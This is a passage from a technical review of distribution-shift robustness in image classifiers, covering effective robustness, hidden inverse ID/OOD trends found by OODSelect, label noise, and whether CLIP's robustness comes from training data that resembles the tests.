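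|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 64.3% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | 85.9% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| DINOv2, giant | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion parameters | 87.9% | 79.3% | 85.2% | 64.0% | 81.6% | 71.9% |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
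| SigLIP 2, giant | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| PEcore, 2 billion parameters | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |

EVA-CLIP has nine times as many parameters as PEcore but scores lower on every test. Web-DINO and DINOv3 are the same size, yet DINOv3 is 15.5 points ahead on ImageNet-R and only 2.5 ahead on ImageNet. DINOv3 also comes close to the models trained with text, which supports the claim that language supervision is not necessary for robustness. The smaller DINOv3 models would allow a newer comparison by size, but *CanViT* (2026) notes that their makers reported accuracy on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version, instead of standard ImageNet.

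The line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts a model's ImageNetV2 accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy, and effective robustness is how far the model scores above that line. DINOv3 scores 88.4% on ImageNet, or 1.195 probits, so the line predicts 0.946 × 1.195 − 0.309 = 0.821 probits on ImageNetV2, or 79.4%. It scores 81.4%, which is 2.0 points higher. SigLIP 2 is 1.2 points above the line and PEcore 0.9. DINOv3's gap between the two test sets is 7.0 points, compared with 11.9 for ResNet-101, and its higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for about 3 of the 5 points of improvement. With 10,000 test pictures, a lead of 1 or 2 points over the line is only slightly larger than the sampling error.

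Zero-shot models are further above this line. Bolya and colleagues report 83.3% on ImageNet and 77.8% on ImageNetV2 for an intermediate zero-shot version of their model. The line predicts 72.7% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is 5.1 points. That is about the same as CLIP's 5.8 in 2021, although zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by 7 points between the two models.

A cautious estimate of how far DINOv3 exceeds the baseline on ImageNet-R, Sketch and ObjectNet assumes that the baseline line passes through ResNet-101 and has a probit slope of 2, more than twice the slope for ImageNetV2. At DINOv3's ImageNet accuracy, this line would predict 74.3% on ImageNet-R, 61.7% on Sketch and 69.6% on ObjectNet. DINOv3 scores 16.8, 9.6 and 9.4 points higher, respectively. A shallower line would make these differences larger.

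| Test set | ResNet-101's gap | DINOv3's gap | DINOv3's effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 11.9 | 7.0 | About 2 points |
| ImageNet-R | 38.5 | −2.7 | Probably more than 16 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 51.0 | 17.1 | Probably more than 9 points |
| ObjectNet | 43.6 | 9.4 | Probably more than 9 points |
| ImageNet-A | 73.5 | 1.5 | No useful estimate |

The gap has therefore shrunk on every variant, and effective robustness has clearly risen on the three with large changes of style or viewpoint. ImageNet-R, like ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, has fewer classes than ImageNet, so its negative gap does not mean that art is easier to recognise than photographs.

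On ImageNet-A, a shrinking gap is weak evidence of effective robustness because the baseline is so steep. A straight line that starts at ResNet-101 and rises 8 points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet would reach 100% by DINOv3's ImageNet accuracy.

### Multimodal language models as image classifiers

A multimodal language model accepts pictures and text and answers in words. Many such models contain a pretrained image network like those above, so they might inherit its robustness. Their accuracy is harder to measure, because a model may describe a picture correctly without naming any ImageNet class.

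In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of scoring the answers. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 classes and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. Matching answers outside the list to the closest class name raised its score to 52.7%. When the model named the object freely and a program then found the closest class, it scored 62.0%. Multiple-choice questions inflate scores, and replacing random wrong options with easily confused ones lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%.

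Errors in ImageNet's labels also distort the comparison with other image classifiers. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 pictures from 625 classes and allowed several correct answers per picture.

| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |

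GPT-4o's deficit against EVA-02 fell from 13.7 points to 7.7. On the 1,894 images whose single new label contradicts the original, GPT-4o was right on 38.3% and EVA-02 on 26.8%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

Learned mistakes are scored as correct on ImageNet but may not be on a new test set, which could explain part of a supervised model's measured gap. Kisel and colleagues did not measure this effect because they tested only ImageNet pictures. They used GPT-4o because technical problems prevented a reliable test of GPT-5, and newer models may do better.

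*VLM Robustness*, an unfinished and undated draft, compares more than 60 multimodal language models with more than 60 image networks on ImageNet and its variants. Each question offers five classes, with wrong options similar in meaning to the right one. The language models had a smaller average gap in accuracy between the original and shifted images, but their accuracies on the two sets also fell on a line when plotted against each other.

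In the draft, using different prompts, lower picture resolutions or different language models did not move the results off that line. The choice of image network mattered most, and models with SigLIP were more robust than those with CLIP. These findings fit the view that robustness comes largely from visual pretraining, but they are preliminary, and the draft does not establish why adding a language model brings the two accuracies closer together.

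## The view that average scores hide worse failures

Researchers average each model's results over the whole shifted test set before fitting a line between ID and OOD accuracy. Some researchers think this average hides the failures that matter most. A test set contains many kinds of example, and a model with higher ID accuracy can do better on most of them but worse on a large minority. Its average is still higher, so the models still follow an upward line.

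These critics argue that the line doesn't show that spurious correlations are rare in practice, because it could look the same if they were common but harmed only some of the examples. A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but, in the shifted data, either doesn't predict it or predicts it in reverse. For example, most photographs of cows have grass in the background, so a network that relies on the grass gains ID accuracy but gets cows on a beach wrong. If networks often did this, one might expect those with higher ID accuracy to have lower OOD accuracy. They seldom do on standard tests, which is why some researchers infer that spurious correlations are rare.

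### How opposite trends produce a rising line

Suppose a park's old cameras work only by day, while 30% of the photographs from its new cameras are taken at night in infrared. Three networks differ in how much they rely on fur colour, which helps by day but doesn't show in infrared. All the figures are invented.

| Network | ID accuracy | New day pictures | New night pictures | All new pictures |
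|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Overall OOD accuracy rises by 4 points for every 5 points of ID accuracy, and the three networks lie exactly on a straight line. From each network to the next, accuracy falls by 10 points on the night pictures and rises by 10 points on the others. If *w* is the share of night pictures, overall accuracy changes by 10 × (1 − *w*) − 10 × *w* = 10 − 20*w* points at each step. The overall trend therefore stays positive as long as night pictures make up less than half of the test. A rising line limits how many pictures can follow the opposite trend and how steep that trend can be, but such a trend can still exist.

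### Searching for the hidden groups

In this example we knew to separate day from night. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called OODSelect that looks for such groups without any information about what the examples have in common. It works in four steps:

1. Train many varied models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
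2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on each OOD example.
3. Choose a subset size *S* and give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ × (*S* − sum of the weights)².

The correlation is Pearson's, which ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to *S*, and λ sets how strictly it does so. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, and the examples with weights near 1 form the subset.

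Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% to calculate the correlations they report. Any inverse trend they report therefore appears in models that were not used to choose the examples.

The largest subset, as a share of its test set, came from chest X-rays, where the task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The training images came from four collections and the 71,433 OOD images from a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all the OOD images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, or 77% of them. For camera traps, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 photographs from a new location and −0.77 on 1,000 selected ones. The selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out include well-centred bobcats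 in daylight.

For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is much less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| OOD test data | Correlation on all data | Subset size | Share of test | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
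| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs of five kinds of object | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches of seven kinds of object | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

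The X-ray figure of −0.60 comes from a plot in the paper, but the paper's full list of results gives −0.46 for the same subset size. Both are negative, and the listed correlation on 50,000 images is −0.83. The camera-trap result is less secure, because the rank correlation on the 1,000 photographs is only −0.22. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive on PACS and one of the tissue hospitals.

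### Whether the search creates the groups it finds

One objection is that a search through 71,433 images can find a subset with almost any property. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the inverse trend persists in models not used in the search. On X-rays, the trend was weaker but still present when the search and test models had different types of architecture. Subsets of different sizes, each found by a separate search, overlapped more than random subsets would.

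The PACS result is also evidence against the objection. If the search could produce a large inverse group from any data, it should have produced one from PACS, but it found only 250 sketches, with a correlation of −0.30 (standard error 0.17). The test's small size does not explain this, since the search found a group of 800 in VLCS, which has even fewer images.

Salaudeen and colleagues ran two controls. The first used random subsets, which generally showed a strong positive correlation, for example 0.84 on 55,000 X-rays. The second used the images that models most often misclassified. The correlation there was usually near zero, so they conclude that OODSelect does not simply pick out difficult images. This control is weaker than it looks, because its smallest subsets probably contain only images that every model gets wrong, and no trend can appear when all models have the same accuracy.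 On the 5,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation was −0.40 rather than near zero.

These checks make it unlikely that the inverse trends are accidents of the search. But the size of a subset can greatly overstate how many of its images are responsible for the trend. Suppose a test has 100 images:

| Images | Weak model gets right | Strong model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy ones | 60 | 60 |
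| 25 that favour the strong model | 10 | 20 |
| 15 that favour the weak model | 9 | 6 |
| All 100 | 79 | 86 |

Removing the 25 images that favour the strong model leaves 75, of which the weak model gets 69 right and the strong model 66. Three-quarters of the test shows an inverse trend, but only 15 images cause it, and the strong model scores 4 points lower. Held-out models would show the same pattern. The X-ray result therefore does not mean that better models do worse on each kind of image among the 55,000, and we cannot tell from the correlation alone how much accuracy they lose.

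Wrong labels in the OOD data could also produce an inverse group without any spurious correlation. In a two-class task, a model that is right about 70% of images will match about 30% of the wrong labels, while one that is right about 90% will match only 10%. Because weak models match some of the wrong labels, mislabeled images need not be among the most misclassified. The control with misclassified images that Salaudeen and colleagues use may therefore miss some label errors, though they think it deals with them.

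Knowing what the selected images have in common would help settle the cause. Among the selected X-rays, 68% had a label for miscellaneous pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% of the full test set. The shares of men and women, ethnic groups and patients with medical devices also differed. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected pictures differed from the rest. One suggestion for VLCS, which shows birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers concede that this method was unreliable.

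The evidence that hidden inverse trends exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that spurious correlations cause them. According to the preprint's abstract, the positive overall correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation. The wording in the conference version is "can be", which fits the evidence better.

Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the inverse trend. On the selected subsets, their correlations between ID and OOD accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This suggests that the trend depends on what models learn from their training data rather than on a fixed property of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking these positive correlations as evidence of robustness. The models may have trained on both sets of images or on neither, so the division into ID and OOD may not be meaningful for them.

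### Why the choice of models matters

The trend also depends on which models researchers compare. Imagine networks that identify an animal by its background in a share *p* of photographs and by its shape in the rest. Shape gives the right answer with probability *q* in both valleys of a park. The background gives it 95% of the time in the old valley but only 40% of the time in the new one. Then

ID accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *q* + 0.95 × *p*

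OOD accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *q* + 0.40 × *p*.

If all the networks use the background in 30% of photographs but their accuracy at recognising shapes ranges from 60% to 90%, ID accuracy rises from 70.5% to 91.5% and OOD accuracy from 54% to 75%. Plotting OOD against ID accuracy then gives a rising line, even though every network relies on a spurious correlation. If the networks all recognise shapes with 80% accuracy but range from never using the background to using it half the time, ID accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5% while OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. A comparison of networks that differ mostly in how well they recognise shapes will not show this second trend.

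Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed inverse trends for this kind of reason. They took ten networks that the makers of WILDS had trained on tissue slides from different random starting values. They retrained only the final layer of each network, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models with ordinary training.

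They also trained 24 final layers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The penalty measures how similarly each pair of layers' outputs respond to changes in the network's internal features, summed over all pairs. The resulting models covered a much wider range of accuracies.

Among models from a single starting network, OOD accuracy often fell as ID accuracy rose. The effect was small among the ordinary models, whose ID accuracies were very similar, but clear among the diverse ones. In some plots, both accuracies rose together up to a point, after which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy kept rising. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together, the inverse trends disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.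 Wenzel and colleagues had found the same pattern in a large study earlier in 2022.

Model selection can also hide the trade-off. Many studies keep only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy and discard any version that gives up some ID accuracy for higher OOD accuracy. These studies cannot detect the trade-off, however common it is.

Without the diversity penalty, Teney and colleagues found inverse trends of varying strength on four of five further datasets. One dataset contains research papers from different years. Another, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so its shift is partly artificial. On both, the training pass with the highest ID accuracy often did not have the highest OOD accuracy.

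The clearest evidence comes from tissue slides, which Miller and colleagues had already reported as an exception to the linear trend. The diverse models in that experiment are simple classifiers on frozen features, and few people would train a network that way. Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how common inverse trends are. They also note that other methods had exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiment, so the trade-off they observed is not a fixed limit for the task.

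### Wrong labels in the training data

Training data with many wrong labels can make the whole line slope downwards. A network with enough parameters can memorise wrong labels, but the features that indicate the true class do not help it do this, so it must use irrelevant details of individual examples, which may change in new data.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested this on an existing set of satellite images in which the region of the world is a spurious clue to the label. They replaced labels at random with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every noisy training label, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The two rose together when there was no label noise and, though less closely, among networks that had not fully memorised the noisy labels because they were smaller, stopped training early or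 were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. On coloured handwritten digits, the trend also turned negative only at higher levels of noise.

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a bound for a linear classifier. Suppose it gives weight to *k* irrelevant features, with weights between τ and *M* in size, and the shift moves these features against the weights by an average of γ. Let σ describe the random spread of the shift and *C* be the largest score that the classifier gives to any example before the shift. Provided *C* is at most τγ*k*, the shift turns a positive answer negative with probability at least

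1 − exp(−*k* × (τγ − *C*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²)).

With τ = 0.5, *C* = 10 and the other three constants equal to 1, this minimum is 34% for 30 irrelevant features and 89% for 50. Memorising more wrong labels tends to make a classifier use more irrelevant features. At a constant rate of label noise, larger training sets contain more wrong labels, so in simulations they lowered OOD accuracy even though they raised ID accuracy.

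Sanyal and colleagues added extreme noise to the data in the satellite experiment, and the makers of the dataset had deliberately introduced the link between region and label. In Sanyal and colleagues' image experiments, a spurious correlation without label noise was not enough to reverse the trend. This may help explain why positive trends are so common on cleaner datasets.

### Tests that cannot reveal a spurious correlation

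Another possibility is that the standard tests contain few of the shifts that would make spurious correlations harmful. Domain generalization is the study of training methods for unfamiliar data, and many of its methods aim to stop networks from relying on spurious correlations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine algorithms on seven datasets. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, matched the best results on all seven datasets when it was carefully implemented.

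Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that good results on these tests do not show that ordinary training is robust, because the tests are wrong for that purpose. If cows stand on grass in the new photographs too, a network that relies on grass will do well, and its score will not distinguish it from one that recognises cows.

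In the formulas above, suppose shape is right 80% of the time and the background is right 90% of the time in the new valley instead of 40%. A network that always uses the background scores 95% on the old photographs and 90% on the new ones, while one that never uses it scores 80% on both. Relying on the background raises both accuracies as long as it is right more often than shape in the new valley. A 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a similar condition for a useful test: the correlation between the label and features that do not cause it must reverse in the new data or become sufficiently weak. Tests in which this correlation reverses do not show a strong positive line.

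If this is right, a strong linear trend is a reason not to use a test for comparing methods that target spurious correlations, but the test may still be useful for other purposes. If photographs from the cameras a park will use show a positive trend, the park has learned something about its own problem, even if the photographs are a poor test of whether networks recognise animals by their shape. Rejecting every test that shows a linear trend also risks circularity, because the remaining tests will make harmful spurious correlations seem common. Researchers need representative data to establish how often these correlations occur in practice.

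### Worst-group accuracy when the source of the data changes

One can also track groups that are known in advance instead of searching for hidden ones. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of the test data where it does worst. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured it for text from two sources. In one dataset, the task is to detect mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes. If one source has many more notes with such mentions, a model can learn to recognise the source from its abbreviations or style and use that to guess the answer.

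Tan and colleagues created this situation by resampling real text. In training, about 20% of the examples from one source and about 80% of those from the other were positive. They reversed these shares in the OOD test but kept the overall share of positive examples and the size of each source the same. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 83% for drug abuse, 37% for predicting deaths from hospital notes and 51% for hate speech.

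Across five runs with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy on the shifted data varied considerably and did not follow worst-group accuracy on the ID data. This is weak evidence against accuracy on the line, because five copies of one model with similar ID scores cannot show whether a much better model would also do better on the shifted data. Tan and colleagues themselves describe accuracy on the line as a useful heuristic for choosing models. Their result does show that ID scores may not help in choosing between repeated training runs of the same model.

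Worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' shares of positive examples (R² of 0.86 to 0.97). Discarding training examples until the label no longer depended on the source raised the three scores to 87%, 47% and 61%, an average of 65%. None of the 15 more complex methods averaged more than 62%.

### What someone choosing a model can still infer

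Those who expect ID and OOD accuracy to rise together can accept most of these findings. Their claim is about average accuracy on the new distribution, and that average is still correct when it hides a group with the inverse trend. If the park with infrared cameras wants to label as many photographs correctly as possible, network C is still the best choice, with an accuracy of 75% compared with 67% for network A. The critics' own data support this point, since the overall correlations in the OODSelect experiments were between 0.80 and 0.99.

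OODSelect also needs labels for the new data. Without them, nobody can use it to find the inverse group, and choosing a model with low ID accuracy in the hope of better results on some unknown group would usually reduce average accuracy. Miller and colleagues suggest that, where the correlation holds, developers could simplify their work by concentrating on one metric. Wenzel and colleagues likewise recommend focusing mainly on reducing ID error to improve OOD accuracy.

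Even for the average, this advice is more reliable on some datasets than on others. Choosing between models depends on their order, so rank correlation is more relevant than how closely the scores fit a line. In the OODSelect experiments, the rank correlation over the full tests was 0.84 for X-rays but only 0.48 for one of the tissue hospitals. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the model with higher ID accuracy would also have higher OOD accuracy in about 82% of random pairs for the X-rays and 67% for that hospital, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking would be more reliable than this for pairs with a large difference in ID accuracy and less reliable for close pairs.

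The average is also the wrong target if some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose the park mainly wants to detect a rare animal that comes out only at night. Network A is then the better choice, because its accuracy on night pictures is 60% and network C's is 40%. The park could discover this by labelling 200 night pictures. The standard error of each network's accuracy would be about 3.5 points, small enough to make a 20-point difference clear. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, including accuracy on more than one distribution. Tracking several measures is practical when people can name the groups that matter in advance, but it doesn't reveal failures in groups that nobody has thought to check.

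## Whether pretrained models had already seen the test conditions

Sketches are new to a network trained only on photographs, but CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, which is full of sketches, paintings and photographs taken from odd angles. Its high score on ImageNet-Sketch may mean that it can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, or that its training data already covered the style. Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, but that finding fits either explanation.

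Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. It can include copies of the test pictures, and it can include many other pictures of the same kind, such as sketches of other objects by other people. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls the second kind of overlap domain contamination. Copies are easier to find, so researchers dealt with them first.

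### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. These copies are too few to explain much of a model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Even if a model got every copied sketch right, that would add only about 1.6 points to a score of 50%.

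Mayilvahanan and colleagues then looked for looser resemblance, which they measured by the cosine similarity between the features a CLIP network computes for two pictures. A CLIP model trained on LAION was right on 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the training data and on up to 69% of those with a copy there. The matches may not explain the difference, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and drawn more often. So the researchers removed the matches from the training data and trained new models.

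For each test picture, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was more similar than that, which excluded far more than near-copies. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they would remove a LAION picture with a similarity of 0.7 to the sketch and keep one with 0.5. Afterwards, LAION was no closer to any test picture than ImageNet was.

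They applied it to a version of LAION without internal duplicates, about 200 million pictures, to which they had added ImageNet's training set.

| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without pictures close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without pictures close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
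| Without pictures close to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The trend line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with 68.3% on ImageNet. CLIP still scored 44.8% after close matches to the test images were removed from its training data, keeping about 31 of its original 36 points of effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches were not the main cause and that CLIP had learned more general features from a large and varied dataset.

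They did not claim to have removed every sketch, and they doubted that anyone could define the category well enough to do so. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as a sketch.

### Removing a whole kind of picture

A year later, a team with the same lead author attempted it. They sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, mainly by texture. A picture that kept its fine texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture, such as a cartoon or a pencil drawing, counted as a rendition. Collages and other mixed cases were labelled ambiguous. One author labelled the pictures. When two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority verdict matched the original label 93% of the time.

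They used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest of LAION. They accepted a picture only if the classifier's confidence passed a threshold at which 98% of accepted pictures in a validation set had the right label. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the collection as too uncertain.

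The test sets also needed cleaning. Of 1,000 pictures from the painting section of DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and drawings, 101 were natural images. Removing such pictures matters because a model trained on photographs can classify them correctly even if it cannot classify paintings.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained the same CLIP network on several sets of about 57 million pictures each. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five with natural images and seven with renditions.

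| Training data | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural pictures replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on a random sample, but no less accurate on natural images. Clear renditions are enough to restore the lost accuracy. The two mixed training sets, unlike the random sample, contain no ambiguous pictures, yet models trained on them did slightly better on renditions.

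Training on more photographs did not close the gap. On most of the rendition tests, models trained on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random samples of the same size, whether the training sets held 4 million pictures or 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, which is a reasonable guess, though current models train on billions of pictures. They did not control which objects appeared in each set. If LAION's drawings show more of the tested objects than its photographs do, that explains part of the gap.

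The result applies only to renditions. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the CLIP models trained on natural pictures were as far above the ImageNet line as those trained on all of LAION. Sketches and paintings in the training data therefore do not explain CLIP's advantage on oddly placed objects. Photographs of oddly placed objects might explain it, but this experiment did not remove them.

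### Why both results can be right

The 2023 experiment seemed to show that CLIP didn't need training pictures that resembled the test, while the 2024 experiment seemed to show that it did need renditions. Counts from the sorting classifiers help explain the difference. LAION without duplicates contains about 16 million clear renditions. After the 2023 experiment removed 12.4 million pictures, at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million were still clear renditions, which is about 12 million, or three-quarters of the original number.

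The 2023 study removed from CLIP's training data the sketches that looked most like the test sketch of a dog, but it kept photographs of dogs, sketches of cats and probably some less similar sketches of dogs. CLIP could learn from these how a drawing differs from a photograph. The 2024 model, trained on natural pictures, had almost nothing to learn this from.

Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs training examples in the same style as the test pictures, but not a close match for each picture. Recognising a familiar object in a familiar style takes more than memory, but it doesn't show that CLIP can cope with a new style. Neither experiment tested this directly. A direct test would require removing every sketch of certain animals from the training data and keeping the sketches of all the others.

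The 2023 result has already misled other researchers. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to reproduce the internal features of CLIP and other pretrained models. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on the ImageNet variants their effective robustness was only about halfway between that of ordinary networks and that of the originals. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the originals did better because they had seen the shifted data, but rejected this explanation, citing the 2023 experiment. The 2024 results make it possible again. Prior exposure is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because Proteus, the copy of DINOv2 trained only on ImageNet pictures, came within a point of the original on sketches.

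### The choice of reference data

Effective robustness has a related problem because researchers usually measure ID accuracy on ImageNet, which is in-distribution only for models trained on it. For a model trained on web pictures, ImageNet is itself a mild shift, so the model scores lower there than its general ability would suggest. The line then predicts too low an accuracy for the model on the shifted test, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

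*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ID test set can change which models look more robust. It compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it was measured on held-out YFCC pictures.

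Their remedy is to use both references at once. Let *x* be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and *y* its accuracy on held-out pictures from the other training source. Instead of a line, they fit a plane on the logit scale:

predicted OOD accuracy = expit(*a* × logit(*x*) + *b* × logit(*y*) + *c*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), expit converts the result back to an accuracy, and the fit determines *a*, *b* and *c*.

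Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *c* is −0.4. One model scores 75% on ImageNet and 55% on web pictures, while a web-trained model scores 55% and 75%. The logits of 75% and 55% are 1.10 and 0.20, so both models get 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.4 = 0.25, or a predicted accuracy of 56%. If both score 56% on the shifted test, neither has any effective robustness. Someone who looked only at ImageNet would call the web-trained model robust because it matched the other on the shifted test despite scoring 20 points lower on ImageNet.

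Shi and colleagues trained models on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pictures, and on mixtures of the two to fit the plane. The LAION pictures have no class labels, so the researchers made a test set by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. A line fitted to ImageNet accuracy alone explained little of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy across the 107 models, with an R² of 0.22. The plane raised R² to 0.98. Over four shifted tests, the LAION models averaged 6.0 points above the line and the ImageNet models 5.1 points below it. Both groups' average deviation from the plane was 0.0.

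A stricter check uses models that were not included in the fit. Shi and colleagues downloaded LAION-trained versions of OpenCLIP, a family of open models built like CLIP.

| Shifted test | Effective robustness, ImageNet as reference | Effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7 points | 0.4 points |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8 points | 7.5 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.9 points | −1.3 points |
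| ObjectNet | 6.9 points | −1.4 points |
| Average | 22.6 points | 1.3 points |

Only about 6% of the average advantage remains, and nearly all of that is on ImageNet-R. The method also removes most of the lead that ImageNet networks have over the usual CIFAR-10 line. On CIFAR-10.2, that lead falls from 3.9 points to 0.6 when ImageNet is added to CIFAR-10 as a reference.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. That conclusion depends on whether it is right to control for accuracy on web pictures. Classifiers that sort images by type, at their ordinary settings, label about 14% of LAION as renditions, compared with 1% of ImageNet, so a test drawn from LAION probably includes art and drawings. A model that is good at art will score higher on that test, and the plane will then predict a higher score on ImageNet-R. In that case the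 result does not show that CLIP is bad at art, because the method has counted art as familiar.

If training on LAION did make models more robust in some deeper sense, the same models would also have high accuracy on LAION pictures, and the robustness would appear in the fit as an effect of that accuracy. The plane predicts well for the mixed models and OpenCLIP, but this does not solve the problem, because robustness and LAION accuracy would rise together in those models too.

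The method also requires a test set from each model's training data. OpenAI has kept CLIP's training data private, so the figures are for open reproductions of CLIP, not the original.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

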